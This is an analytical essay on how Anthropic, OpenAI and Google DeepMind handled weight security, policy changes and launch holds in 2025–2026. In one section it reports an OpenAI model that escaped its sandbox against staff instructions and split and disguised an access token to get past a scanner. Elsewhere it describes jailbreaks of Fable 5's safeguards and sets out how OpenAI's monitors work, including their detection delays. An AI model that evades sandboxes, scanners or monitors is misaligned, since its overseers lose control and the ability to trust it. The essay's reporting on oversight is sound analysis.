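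Anthropic disclosed some of the remaining work. Its next steps included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some people or systems were still exempt from some of the rules, though it did not say how many. It also said that its first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

To meet the deployment standard, which covers misuse by customers, Anthropic relied mainly on classifiers. It wrote out which requests about weapons it would forbid and which it would permit, generated examples from that document, and trained the classifiers on them to check users' inputs and Opus 4's outputs. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons. They were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, methods of prompting that reliably get past a model's safeguards, because Anthropic thought a weapon-maker would need long and repeated help. They were not designed to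 block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula for sarin.

Anthropic also paid researchers to find jailbreaks, monitored conversations after the fact with slower and more accurate classifiers, and aimed to respond to new jailbreaks within days or weeks. Its testers had already found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, and the company said it had found effective fixes. Anthropic let some customers with a legitimate need use the model without the classifiers after manually checking their organisation, their record of following its rules and their information security.

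### The change to the insider rule

On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop by changing a footnote about its own employees. In the previous version of the policy, from March, Anthropic promised "robust insider risk controls to mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In the new version, it promised "robust controls to mitigate basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

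The new footnote also defined a basic insider as someone who "does not have persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights", and a sophisticated insider as someone who "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to such systems.

"Sophisticated" therefore refers to an insider's access, not skill. A gifted hacker in the sales department who can't reach those systems is a basic insider, while a new engineer entitled to request an hour's access is a sophisticated one. The two-party procedure still applies to that engineer, but Anthropic no longer claims that its overall security would stop them.

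Anthropic left the rest of the October 2024 list unchanged. For example, ASL-3 still covered criminal gangs and excluded states that target Anthropic specifically.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. For weapons, it was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It thought employees made little difference to the risk because few were capable of stealing the weights. The other capability that requires ASL-3 security is automating the work of a junior AI researcher. There, the company worried mainly about sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not require theft.

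Greenblatt objected the day after the launch that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" was a bad way to run a safety policy. He raised several objections, some stronger than others.

Greenblatt's first point was that outsiders could not tell how big the change was, because Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes weights or how many employees could get access to one. He guessed that it might be a large share of the technical staff.

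He also argued that excluding insiders weakens the defence against groups that ASL-3 still covers. Criminal gangs commonly break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't withstand its own engineers may not withstand a gang impersonating one. Two-party control, which was designed for this situation, partly answers the objection, but an intruder could wait until the real engineer's request is approved and then use the open session.

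The main disagreement on weapons is about what happens after a theft. Anthropic's argument treats the number of employees who could steal the weights as a guide to the risk. But a single thief could post the weights online for anyone to use, and no developer could recall them. Greenblatt made a similar point, noting that people may steal a valuable model for reasons unrelated to weapons and that it could then spread. Anthropic's report on ASL-3, published eight days after the amendment, says that stolen weights could give malicious users the "persistent and unfettered access" on which its weapons scenario depends. The company can hold both views if it thinks a thief would probably keep the model private, but it did not argue for that in the changelog.

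Greenblatt thought that a less careful developer could use stolen weights to speed up its own AI research considerably. He added that ASL-3 security has to be good enough for every model below ASL-4, which could include very powerful ones. This objection applies more to later models, since Opus 4 came under ASL-3 because of weapons. He was "somewhat sympathetic" to Anthropic's view that security mattered less where weapons were the only concern.

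Greenblatt's most serious suspicion concerned compliance. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could not rule out the threshold. If it reached that conclusion before 14 May, the older, stricter footnote applied, and Greenblatt asked why Anthropic would loosen a requirement it already met. He suggested some innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the stricter rule with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or a late security review might have found a gap that the company covered for a few days. Anthropic might also have reached its conclusion after 14 May, but he hoped it hadn't, because that would have been only about a week before release. Published evidence does not show which of these happened, and Greenblatt did not claim that Anthropic had broken its rules. He also wrote that a short period of weaker security for Opus 4 was not a big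 deal at the current level of risk, and that other companies' security commitments were worse.

Anthropic called the amendment "a minor revision" in its public log of policy changes. The word "quietly" is only partly fair, because the company published the new text with an explanation and a comparison against the old one, and Greenblatt credited it for doing so. The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic loosened a condition eight days before the first launch it applied to and did not explain why the change had to happen then.

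A spokesperson defended the way Anthropic changes its policy, but in response to a different complaint. Obsolete had pointed out that in 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and that it had since dropped the promise. The spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, saying the board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic later told Obsolete that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the original promise had also covered the tests that would give early warning of them. The changelog for March 2025 records the decision to drop that promise, on the grounds that keeping it would add unnecessary complexity.

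The chief executive can't rewrite the policy alone because the board must approve changes. The only party this requirement brings in with an interest in keeping the conditions strict is a trust, and the board must consult the trust but doesn't need its agreement. As Obsolete noted, Anthropic judges its own compliance and risks only its reputation if it falls short.

### Whether the launch waited

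The four tests give no grounds for calling the launch of Opus 4 a security delay. Anthropic named security as the reason for adding protections but did not say that it had delayed the model. Neither its announcement nor its report on ASL-3 mentions an earlier planned date or a step that Anthropic held back. Anthropic released the model and activated the protections together, which shows only that both were ready by 22 May.

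Anthropic's known preparations suggest that it tried to avoid having to wait. In October 2024 it published non-binding plans for its ASL-3 safeguards, including two-person approval and approved-software lists, and said that many of the security measures were already in place. Limits on outgoing traffic were not among them, so the company added those in the seven months before launch. Before releasing Opus 4, it also invited outside researchers to attack the new classifiers on Sonnet 3.7. A developer that prepares this way can apply a strict condition without delaying a launch, so the absence of a delay does not mean that the condition was meaningless.

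It is also possible that Opus 4 was ready in early May and Anthropic held it for two weeks to finish the classifiers or the traffic limits. The public documents would look the same either way, so telling the difference would require the company's internal release schedule or testimony from an employee who had seen it.

None of the outside checks on Anthropic would show whether the launch date had moved. Its certifications cover general information security. Under its policy, Anthropic promises to tell the American government when a model needs more than ASL-2 protections, and to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check that it followed its own procedures. Either of these might show that the protections existed, but a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had followed every step without learning whether it had delayed the launch.

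If evidence of a postponed launch appeared, it would still matter which protection Anthropic had been waiting for, because delaying a launch does little to secure weights that already exist. Anthropic has not said when each of its new security controls took effect, so the weights may have had ASL-3 security for months before the launch, or only for days.

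## June 2025 to July 2026: why launches were not held back for weight security

Between June 2025 and July 2026, no frontier developer publicly reported holding back a model because its weights might be stolen. Developers did restrict models for other reasons. Anthropic kept its most capable model from the general public for months, and OpenAI stopped its own staff from using one of its models. Anthropic also switched off a model three days after launch because of US government restrictions.

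The table lists the launches and holds most relevant to the question. The fourth column gives the weight security that the developer's own framework called for, which the developer may not have had.

| Date | Model | Threshold declared | Weight security called for | What the developer held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution | High standard | Nothing known |
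| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google) | Early warning for weapons of mass destruction | SL2, recommended | Nothing known |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Early warning for cyberattacks | SL2, recommended | Nothing known |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | High in cybersecurity, as a precaution | High standard | Developers' direct access, for a time |
| First half of 2026 | An unnamed long-running model (OpenAI) | None disclosed | Not discussed | Use by its own staff |
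| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking | ASL-3 or better | General release, until June |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | As for Mythos | ASL-3 or better | All access from 12 June to 1 July, after a government order |

OpenAI dealt with uncertainty much as Anthropic had with Opus 4. It had no definite evidence that ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, would help a novice make a biological weapon, but treated it as High anyway. It did the same for hacking with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Concern about misuse led to a small delay in that launch. Paying ChatGPT customers got the model on launch day, but OpenAI held back access through its API, which lets other companies' software call the model, until it could offer this safely.

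Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level (CCL), and a model that triggers an alert may be close to the CCL. The two Gemini models in the table triggered alerts, but Google DeepMind did not declare that either had reached the CCL.

### OpenAI takes a model away from its staff

OpenAI disclosed an earlier problem on 20 July 2026, a week after its agents had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. When a limited group of staff used the model under monitoring, it did things that OpenAI's tests had not predicted.

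In one case, OpenAI gave the model a task from a public contest, which was to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit entries publicly on GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment it ran in, and then submitted a public entry.

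In another, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of digital key. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and put them back together when it needed them. It wrote in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these incidents. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that reads the whole session and can stop it. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. By the time the public learned of the pause, staff had been using the model again for several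 weeks.

This was a real pause, because people were already using the model. OpenAI gave its reason, which was a mixture of containment and alignment, and did not mention theft of weights. It stopped a specific activity and resumed only after the safeguards passed a test, though OpenAI designed and graded the test itself. The escape certainly happened, because the contest entry is public and later contestants credited it. Outsiders cannot check the pause, and OpenAI gave no dates for it.

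Because containment counts as security, this case was a security pause that came before the Astra slowdown. Axios wrote on 7 August that Astra could be the first commitment to slow progress on a model over cyber concerns. OpenAI had said only that staff stopped using the earlier model, not that it slowed the model's development, so both accounts can be right.

### What Anthropic was waiting for with Mythos

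In October 2026 Amodei defended Anthropic's record on X after criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. He listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially and made AI safer. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of them concerned Mythos. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thought the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

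The dates roughly support him. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview inside the company on 24 February, after a review of the model's alignment. Six weeks later, on 7 April, it announced the model and gave access to about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*. Ordinary customers got a model of this class on 9 June, 105 days after the first internal use.

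Some of those 105 days would have passed anyway. Developers test a model between finishing it and selling it, and OpenAI took about seven months to do this with GPT-4. Anthropic never published an earlier launch date for Mythos, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 105 days was the normal wait. The model that customers got in June may also differ from the one that existed in February, since Anthropic sold it under a different name and version number.

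Anthropic said in April that it was restricting access to Mythos because of the risk of misuse. Its security team had found that the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser if told to, according to iPress.ua's *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article. The partners joined Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing such flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* (Romero, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that thousands of severe flaws had already been found.

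The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Mythos* that the model was the first since GPT-2 that its developer did not at first release to the public in any form. He admitted that he was taking Anthropic's word for the danger, but argued that a bluff would have backfired quickly because the world's biggest technology and security firms were using the model and could judge for themselves. This is fairly good evidence of what the model could do, but weaker evidence of why Anthropic restricted it, because partners could test the model but could not see the company's planning.

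Others suspected that cost or limited computing power kept Anthropic from launching more widely. According to iPress.ua's summary, Bloomberg noted that Mythos was large and expensive to run and that Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand for its existing products. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, expected developers to keep their best models private because of a combination of scarce computing power, economics, competitive advantage and safety. Big Technology asked whether the talk of danger was a cover for a shortage of computing power.

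Later events suggest that computing power really was short. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* noted that the model cost more than the older Opus 4.8 and might leave the subscription plans within two weeks if demand was too high. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic let most subscribers use only half their weekly allowance on it for the first week, and planned to charge separately after that.

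But a company that is only short of computers can raise the price or keep a waiting list. A shortage does not explain why Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model in June, selling Fable 5 with heavy safeguards to everyone and giving Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to trusted partners. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic accepted classifiers that interrupted about 5% of ordinary requests, by thezvi's estimate. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on cyber safeguards. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release.

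Bloomberg suggested that Anthropic may also have kept Mythos from most customers to make distillation harder. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, and American companies worried that Chinese rivals were doing this to them. This motive is closer to preventing theft, but distillation copies some of a model's abilities through its answers, without taking the weights. Anthropic did not give it as the reason for the restriction.

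Protecting the weights is the weakest explanation for holding back Mythos. Anthropic had the weights from February at the latest, and its staff used the model throughout. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, says an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement despite the restrictions, but does not say the group copied the weights.

The Mythos delay therefore belongs with those over misuse safeguards, and scarce computing power was probably a second reason. Amodei's stated reason for the delay is credible, but his claim about its length is hard to check.

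### The government's order on Fable 5

A government order forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the American government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had to bar foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the American use of export controls on AI.

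The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, saying that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

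Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and access returned the next day. Some American organisations had got Mythos 5 back a few days earlier with the government's approval.

Almost all of this comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in describing the bypass as minor. Its account agrees with the law firm's on who gave the order and when. The suspension bears on Amodei's claim, although it was not a delay by the developer and did not concern weights. Anthropic said it had waited for stronger safeguards before releasing a Mythos-class model, and within days of the release the government acted as if those safeguards were not strong enough.

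### Anthropic drops the unconditional pause

While these models were appearing, two of the three developers with detailed frameworks rewrote them.

In September 2025 Google DeepMind published a third version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It added a critical capability level (CCL) for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and addressed models that might resist being directed, altered or shut down. It also extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that greatly speed up AI research, so a review can apply to such a model before its launch. The RAND Security Levels that the framework matched to capabilities were still recommendations.

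Anthropic made a larger change. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the pledge to pause with two lists. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and the second sets out what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally.

Anthropic moved strong weight security from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. One recommendation covers models that could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert backing make a chemical or biological weapon that might do far more damage than COVID-19 did. Anthropic thinks every developer of such a model should have security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, which should stop leading state-sponsored hackers. For itself, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which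 does not cover states that target the company. It also recommends SL4 to the industry for models that could automate AI research, but its own plan for those models is to fund "moonshot" security research and keep logs of all critical development work.

Anthropic still promises, in an appendix, to delay under two conditions. Both concern "highly capable" models, which it defines for now as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

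- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

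The most likely situation lies between these. Several companies are close together, some careful and some not, and none knows much about the others' security. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case.

The rewrite did add some checks. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers create anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Previously, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer only had to inform them. Outside reviewers must comment on reports about highly capable models if the public version leaves out a lot. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

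Anthropic argued that a careful developer who stopped alone would let careless developers set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that with this change the company had abandoned, among other things, its commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous.

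Karnofsky (2026), the policy's main author, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. He said the core aims of such policies were to push companies to work harder on protections, to try out practices that regulators could adopt, and to build agreement about the risks, and that a substantial voluntary pause had never been one of them. He accepted that people had easily got the impression of an unconditional promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that.

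Commenters under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong were less forgiving. One recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and wrote that nobody has committed to anything if they can change the commitment whenever they like. A defender of the old policy replied that its text had been very clear about when Anthropic would pause. Both were right, since the conditions were clear but the company could remove them. Karnofsky answered that he had always described such policies as leading to regulation and containing escape clauses. His earlier writing does mention escape clauses, but it also says that companies would delay AI development "if needed", and many readers reasonably took that at face value.

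### Whether the security was simply ready

One explanation for the lack of delays is that developers' security already met their own standards. Meeting a standard becomes easy after the first launch at a given level, because the same controls can cover later models. OpenAI applies the same High security standard whether a model is High in biology or in hacking, so the controls it needed for ChatGPT agent in July 2025 would also serve for GPT-5.3-Codex seven months later. Anthropic had introduced its ASL-3 controls for Opus 4, and its policy required only that it maintain or improve them for Mythos. Although the table has seven rows, OpenAI and Anthropic together faced a new weight-security requirement only once in this period, at the launch of ChatGPT agent, so the lack of delays is not very surprising.

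Most of the evidence that the controls worked comes from the companies themselves. Karnofsky gave a mixed account of Anthropic's controls. He thought the ASL-3 standard had prompted a concerted effort across the company, especially on limiting how fast data could leave its systems. But staff had disagreed about whether the standard required protecting the weights even from skilled engineers with authorised access, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. He believed that Anthropic probably met the less demanding reading even without the limits on outgoing data. He also worried that attention to the weights had crowded out duller work that would have improved the company's overall security.

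An audit dated before one of these launches that showed the required controls in operation would strongly support the claim that security was ready. An employee's account or an incident report showing that a High or ASL-3 model had run without those controls would refute it.

### Standards within reach

The developers wrote the standards themselves, so they could choose ones they were able to meet or change ones they were about to miss. This explanation has better evidence than its rivals because the person who led Anthropic's rewrite of its standards more or less confirmed it.

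The old policy implied that Anthropic's most dangerous future models would need protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky wrote that the company's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching such capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to have that protection in time without pausing AI development, "potentially for years", or investing so much in security that the effect would be similar. He did not think a pause on those terms would be good for Anthropic or for safety. Anthropic expected to break the requirement, so it turned it into a recommendation for the industry.

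The May 2025 amendment that narrowed ASL-3's protection against insiders fits the same pattern on a smaller scale. Google DeepMind's recommendations fit it differently, because Google DeepMind matched its first thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks to SL2, a level low enough that a company of Google's size would not have needed to delay a launch to reach it.

Karnofsky disputed that Anthropic changed the policy to escape an imminent pause. He called the change a correction of design flaws, and did not think the catastrophic risk from current systems was high. He said preparation for the stricter standard had already gone wrong. ASL-3 had been close enough to achieve that people worked urgently on it, but the next level was so remote that staff were choosing between projects unlikely to succeed and ordinary incremental improvements. This is a fair argument for a different rule, but it doesn't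 count against the explanation, because if the flaw was that the policy required a long pause, that flaw is also why no long pause occurred.

The clearest evidence against this explanation would be a developer that admitted missing its own standard, kept the standard unchanged and delayed a launch. No developer did that for weight security between June 2025 and July 2026. Weaker evidence against the explanation would be signs that the models never came near the levels where the stricter standard applied, since removing that standard would then have changed nothing in practice.

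### Judging the model late

If a developer waits until just before launch to decide how dangerous a model is, it is too late to delay training. The weights already exist, and the developer can only delay release and wider internal use. OpenAI's framework allows this timing at the High level.

The explanation that companies did not assess models until launch is too strong. Outsiders usually learn of the ratings on launch day, when companies announce them, but the assessments can happen earlier. Anthropic had prepared its ASL-3 protections before it finished testing Opus 4, and it reviewed Mythos before staff began using it. A better explanation is that the checks came after training, which was too late to ensure that the weights had the right protection as soon as they existed.

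Anthropic first used Mythos internally on the same day that version 3.0 of its policy took effect. No published evidence shows that Anthropic loosened its rules to suit the model, and Karnofsky's account of a year's work on the revision suggests that it did not. But the new rules left a gap that could apply to Mythos. Anthropic must publish a discussion of an internal model that poses significant extra risk within 30 days of determining that it does, but the policy sets no deadline for that determination and does not require internal use to wait for the discussion.

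Lateness also comes partly from reluctance to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. Karnofsky wrote that the old rules had put Anthropic's risk assessment under "distortive pressure". If the declaration would commit a company to years of waiting, its staff have a strong reason to find that the model falls just short, and the evidence is rarely clear enough to rule that finding out. More than nine months after activating ASL-3 for Opus 4, and after a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. It had activated ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. A company can remain in this uncertain position for a long time. Whether it pauses then depends on whether its rule requires a pause when it cannot show that the risk is low, or only when it has compelling evidence that the risk is high.

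Dated records could settle whether this explanation is correct. If a developer's records showed that it had forecast before pretraining that a model would reach a threshold, and had finished the matching security by then, the explanation would be wrong for that developer. Records showing that a threshold decision slipped until after a training run would confirm it.

### The price of stopping first

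Anthropic publicly gave competition as its reason for dropping the pledge. Karnofsky wrote that he never saw the plan as getting responsible companies to slow down while others did not. He also feared that a lone pause on uncertain evidence would look like crying wolf. One LessWrong commenter suggested a financial motive, arguing that Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic listed its shares. Nobody has shown that this determined any decision, but it is a reason to want evidence beyond the company's own account.

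Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos seems to contradict the explanation, because Anthropic was in a close race and still kept its best model from most customers and accepted a loss. By October, according to Constantin, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so the lead it gave up was temporary.

A developer loses less by holding back a release than by holding back training. While Mythos was off the market, Anthropic's staff could use it to build the next model, and about 50 large companies could use it and tell others how good it was. Anthropic lost revenue and market position, but its research could continue. A company that postpones a training run to improve its weight security also loses research time and has nothing to show customers in the meantime. Competition therefore explains fairly well why developers held launches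 and not training. It does not explain why no launch waited for weight security, since a developer would have lost no more by waiting than Anthropic did by holding Mythos. The likelier reason is that holding a launch does little to protect weights that already exist.

By the end of July 2026, no developer without a comfortable lead was known to have stopped a training run for security while its rivals carried on. Such a case would show that competition does not rule out a pause. No internal papers had come to light either showing that a company had considered a security pause and rejected it for reasons other than competition.

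### Pauses that nobody announced

Developers may also have delayed launches for weight security in secret, since they were late to disclose other holds. OpenAI paused internal use of its long-running model, repaired the safeguards and restored access before telling the public. Anthropic had been using Mythos for six weeks before announcing it, and Amodei did not describe what the hold had cost until October.

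Companies also have more reason to hide a delay over weight security than one over misuse. A developer can advertise its model by saying it is too good at hacking, but if it says thieves could probably take the weights, it tells them where to try and admits to customers and regulators that its security fell short.

There are reasons to doubt that developers hid many delays made for weight security. By the autumn of 2026 they had good reason to show restraint, and when Amodei wanted examples of costly caution he cited Mythos. A delay to protect the weights from theft would have served him at least as well, if there had been one he could talk about. Large training runs also involve many employees and suppliers, so long postponements are hard to keep quiet, although a delay of two or three weeks would look like an ordinary schedule slip.

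Release schedules shown to an independent auditor could refute this explanation, as could sworn statements in a company's legal filings, where omitting a known delay might be an offence. A lack of public disclosure cannot refute it. Confirming it would be easier, because one former employee with a dated planning document would be enough.

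## August 2026: OpenAI halts parts of Astra's development

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a different model, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It announced this on 7 August.

In posts dated 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI described five holds, some of them overlapping. Many news outlets reported these as a single pause. A "workload" here is any computing job, such as a training run or a test.

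| What OpenAI held | Start | End | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research workloads in which its frontier models could run code or reach the internet | **No date given**; "immediately" after the Hugging Face incident | Job by job, no dates given | The Hugging Face incident |
| RL training on its latest models meant for release, including some of Astra's | **No date given**; lasted two weeks | No date given; apparently over by 18 August | Time to harden its research systems and extend monitoring |
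| Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | 7 August | No date given; many jobs still stopped on 18 August | Astra might be Critical |
| Its largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra | **No date given**; on hold by 18 August | 28 August | More evidence of alignment, and a safer and more secure training environment |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | **No date given** | Still held on 1 September | None given separately |

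Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it happened, so the first hold probably began around 20 July.

OpenAI's 18 August post described the two-week pause in the past tense. If the pause was over by then, it must have started by 4 August. OpenAI did not reach its conclusion about Astra until 6 August, so that conclusion can't have caused the pause. This is easy to get wrong because the post opened with both events, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* presented the measures as following from both.

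The two-week pause probably also overlapped with the July stop. In RL training, a model has to run to attempt its tasks, and coding tasks require it to execute code, which OpenAI had just stopped. These early holds probably explain Michael Dalton's remark at the Black Hat conference that OpenAI was slowing its research for security. Axios reported that he spoke before the Astra announcement, which came the same week.

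The hold on the largest run is hard to classify as a delay or a pause. In August OpenAI said the "planned" run was on hold, which sounds as if it had not begun, but on 1 September it wrote that it had "restarted" the run. Model weights existed either way, because RL training starts from a pretrained model. The hold kept those weights from becoming more capable but did not make them harder to steal.

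Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued during the pause. She also called it the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety. OpenAI had earlier withdrawn staff access to its long-running model, but that stopped the model's use, not its development.

### What the new requirements protect

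OpenAI's new security requirements apply most strictly to Astra, to models built for hacking and to any other research on cyberattacks. Work that did not meet them had to wait until OpenAI moved it to a more secure environment, and the company moved safety and alignment research first.

First, OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any job that runs code written by a model, and for software that a model could attack through its answers. For example, a program that grades a model's answers has to read them, and an answer crafted to exploit a bug in the grader might take it over.

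The second is a set of network limits, which OpenAI designed so that taking over one job or supporting service would not be enough for a model to reach the internet or the company's other internal networks. An escape should then take at least two failures. OpenAI also removed potentially vulnerable shared services, cut back permanent access rights, and began using its own models to attack these boundaries continuously. By November it had gone further, saying in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the responsible approach was to train frontier models with no live internet access.

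OpenAI explained the third, monitoring, in the most detail. Small detectors read a model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything worrying to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use, its written reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the job unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep working for up to an hour after the system first detects its behaviour, and for longer if detection is slow.

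OpenAI requires this for all RL training and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest released model at the time. Since 7 August it has also monitored every other use of Astra with tools.

Part of the system relies on the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. Forlini pointed out that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

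OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute (the compute used to run a model) being monitored. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a fifth of the machine, which is too high for a training run. If a run uses 1,000 chips for inference as the model attempts tasks and 500 to update its weights, monitoring adds 200 chips, or about 13% of the total. With no spare chips, the run would take about 13% longer. The extra compute will still be needed after the holds end, so OpenAI's research should stay somewhat slower than it would have been without monitoring.

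Isolation, the network limits and monitoring are mainly for containment. The only item that directly concerns theft is "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", which OpenAI included without details in its 7 August list of new controls. It did not say how many people could copy Astra's weights or which attackers it expected to stop, and it did not mention the weights in either of the two longer posts that followed.

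Some of the containment measures hinder thieves. An intruder in one system will find it harder to reach others, and fewer employees have permanent access that an intruder could take over. Monitoring helps much less. OpenAI says its monitoring looks for data theft, but the detectors run while a model is generating text, so they would detect a model trying to steal something but not an employee copying a file.

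OpenAI has published only one line about protecting Astra's weights. This is a serious gap, because anyone who stole them would get a very capable hacking tool without the monitoring. OpenAI may have protected the weights very well, but outsiders have little evidence to judge by.

### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI had previously said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to get that rating. The rating means a model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or can carry out novel attacks on such targets when told only the goal.

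OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. V8 is the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra managed to run its own code on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while generating much less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers.

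Experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Against the browser, it built an attack that began when the browser opened a web file, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

The benchmark scores are the weaker evidence because the Critical threshold is about unknown flaws and the benchmarks mostly use known ones. The browser and operating-system attacks come much closer to meeting the threshold, but it refers to "many" targets and OpenAI published results for a handful. OpenAI also did not explain how much the experts steered the model. It said in its summary that Astra can work without a person "guiding each step", which is a looser standard than no human intervention.

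So OpenAI probably could have argued that Astra had not quite met the threshold, but it chose the stricter rating. That rating is also good advertising. Forlini reported that OpenAI sees selling defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, and customers who want to find flaws in their own software will want the model that is best at finding them. But the rating also imposed extra duties on OpenAI, and a company that only wanted publicity could have published the test results and kept Astra at High.

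### The release on 3 September

OpenAI said on 1 September that its safeguards against people misusing Astra, and against the model taking unauthorised actions by itself, were now good enough to release it.

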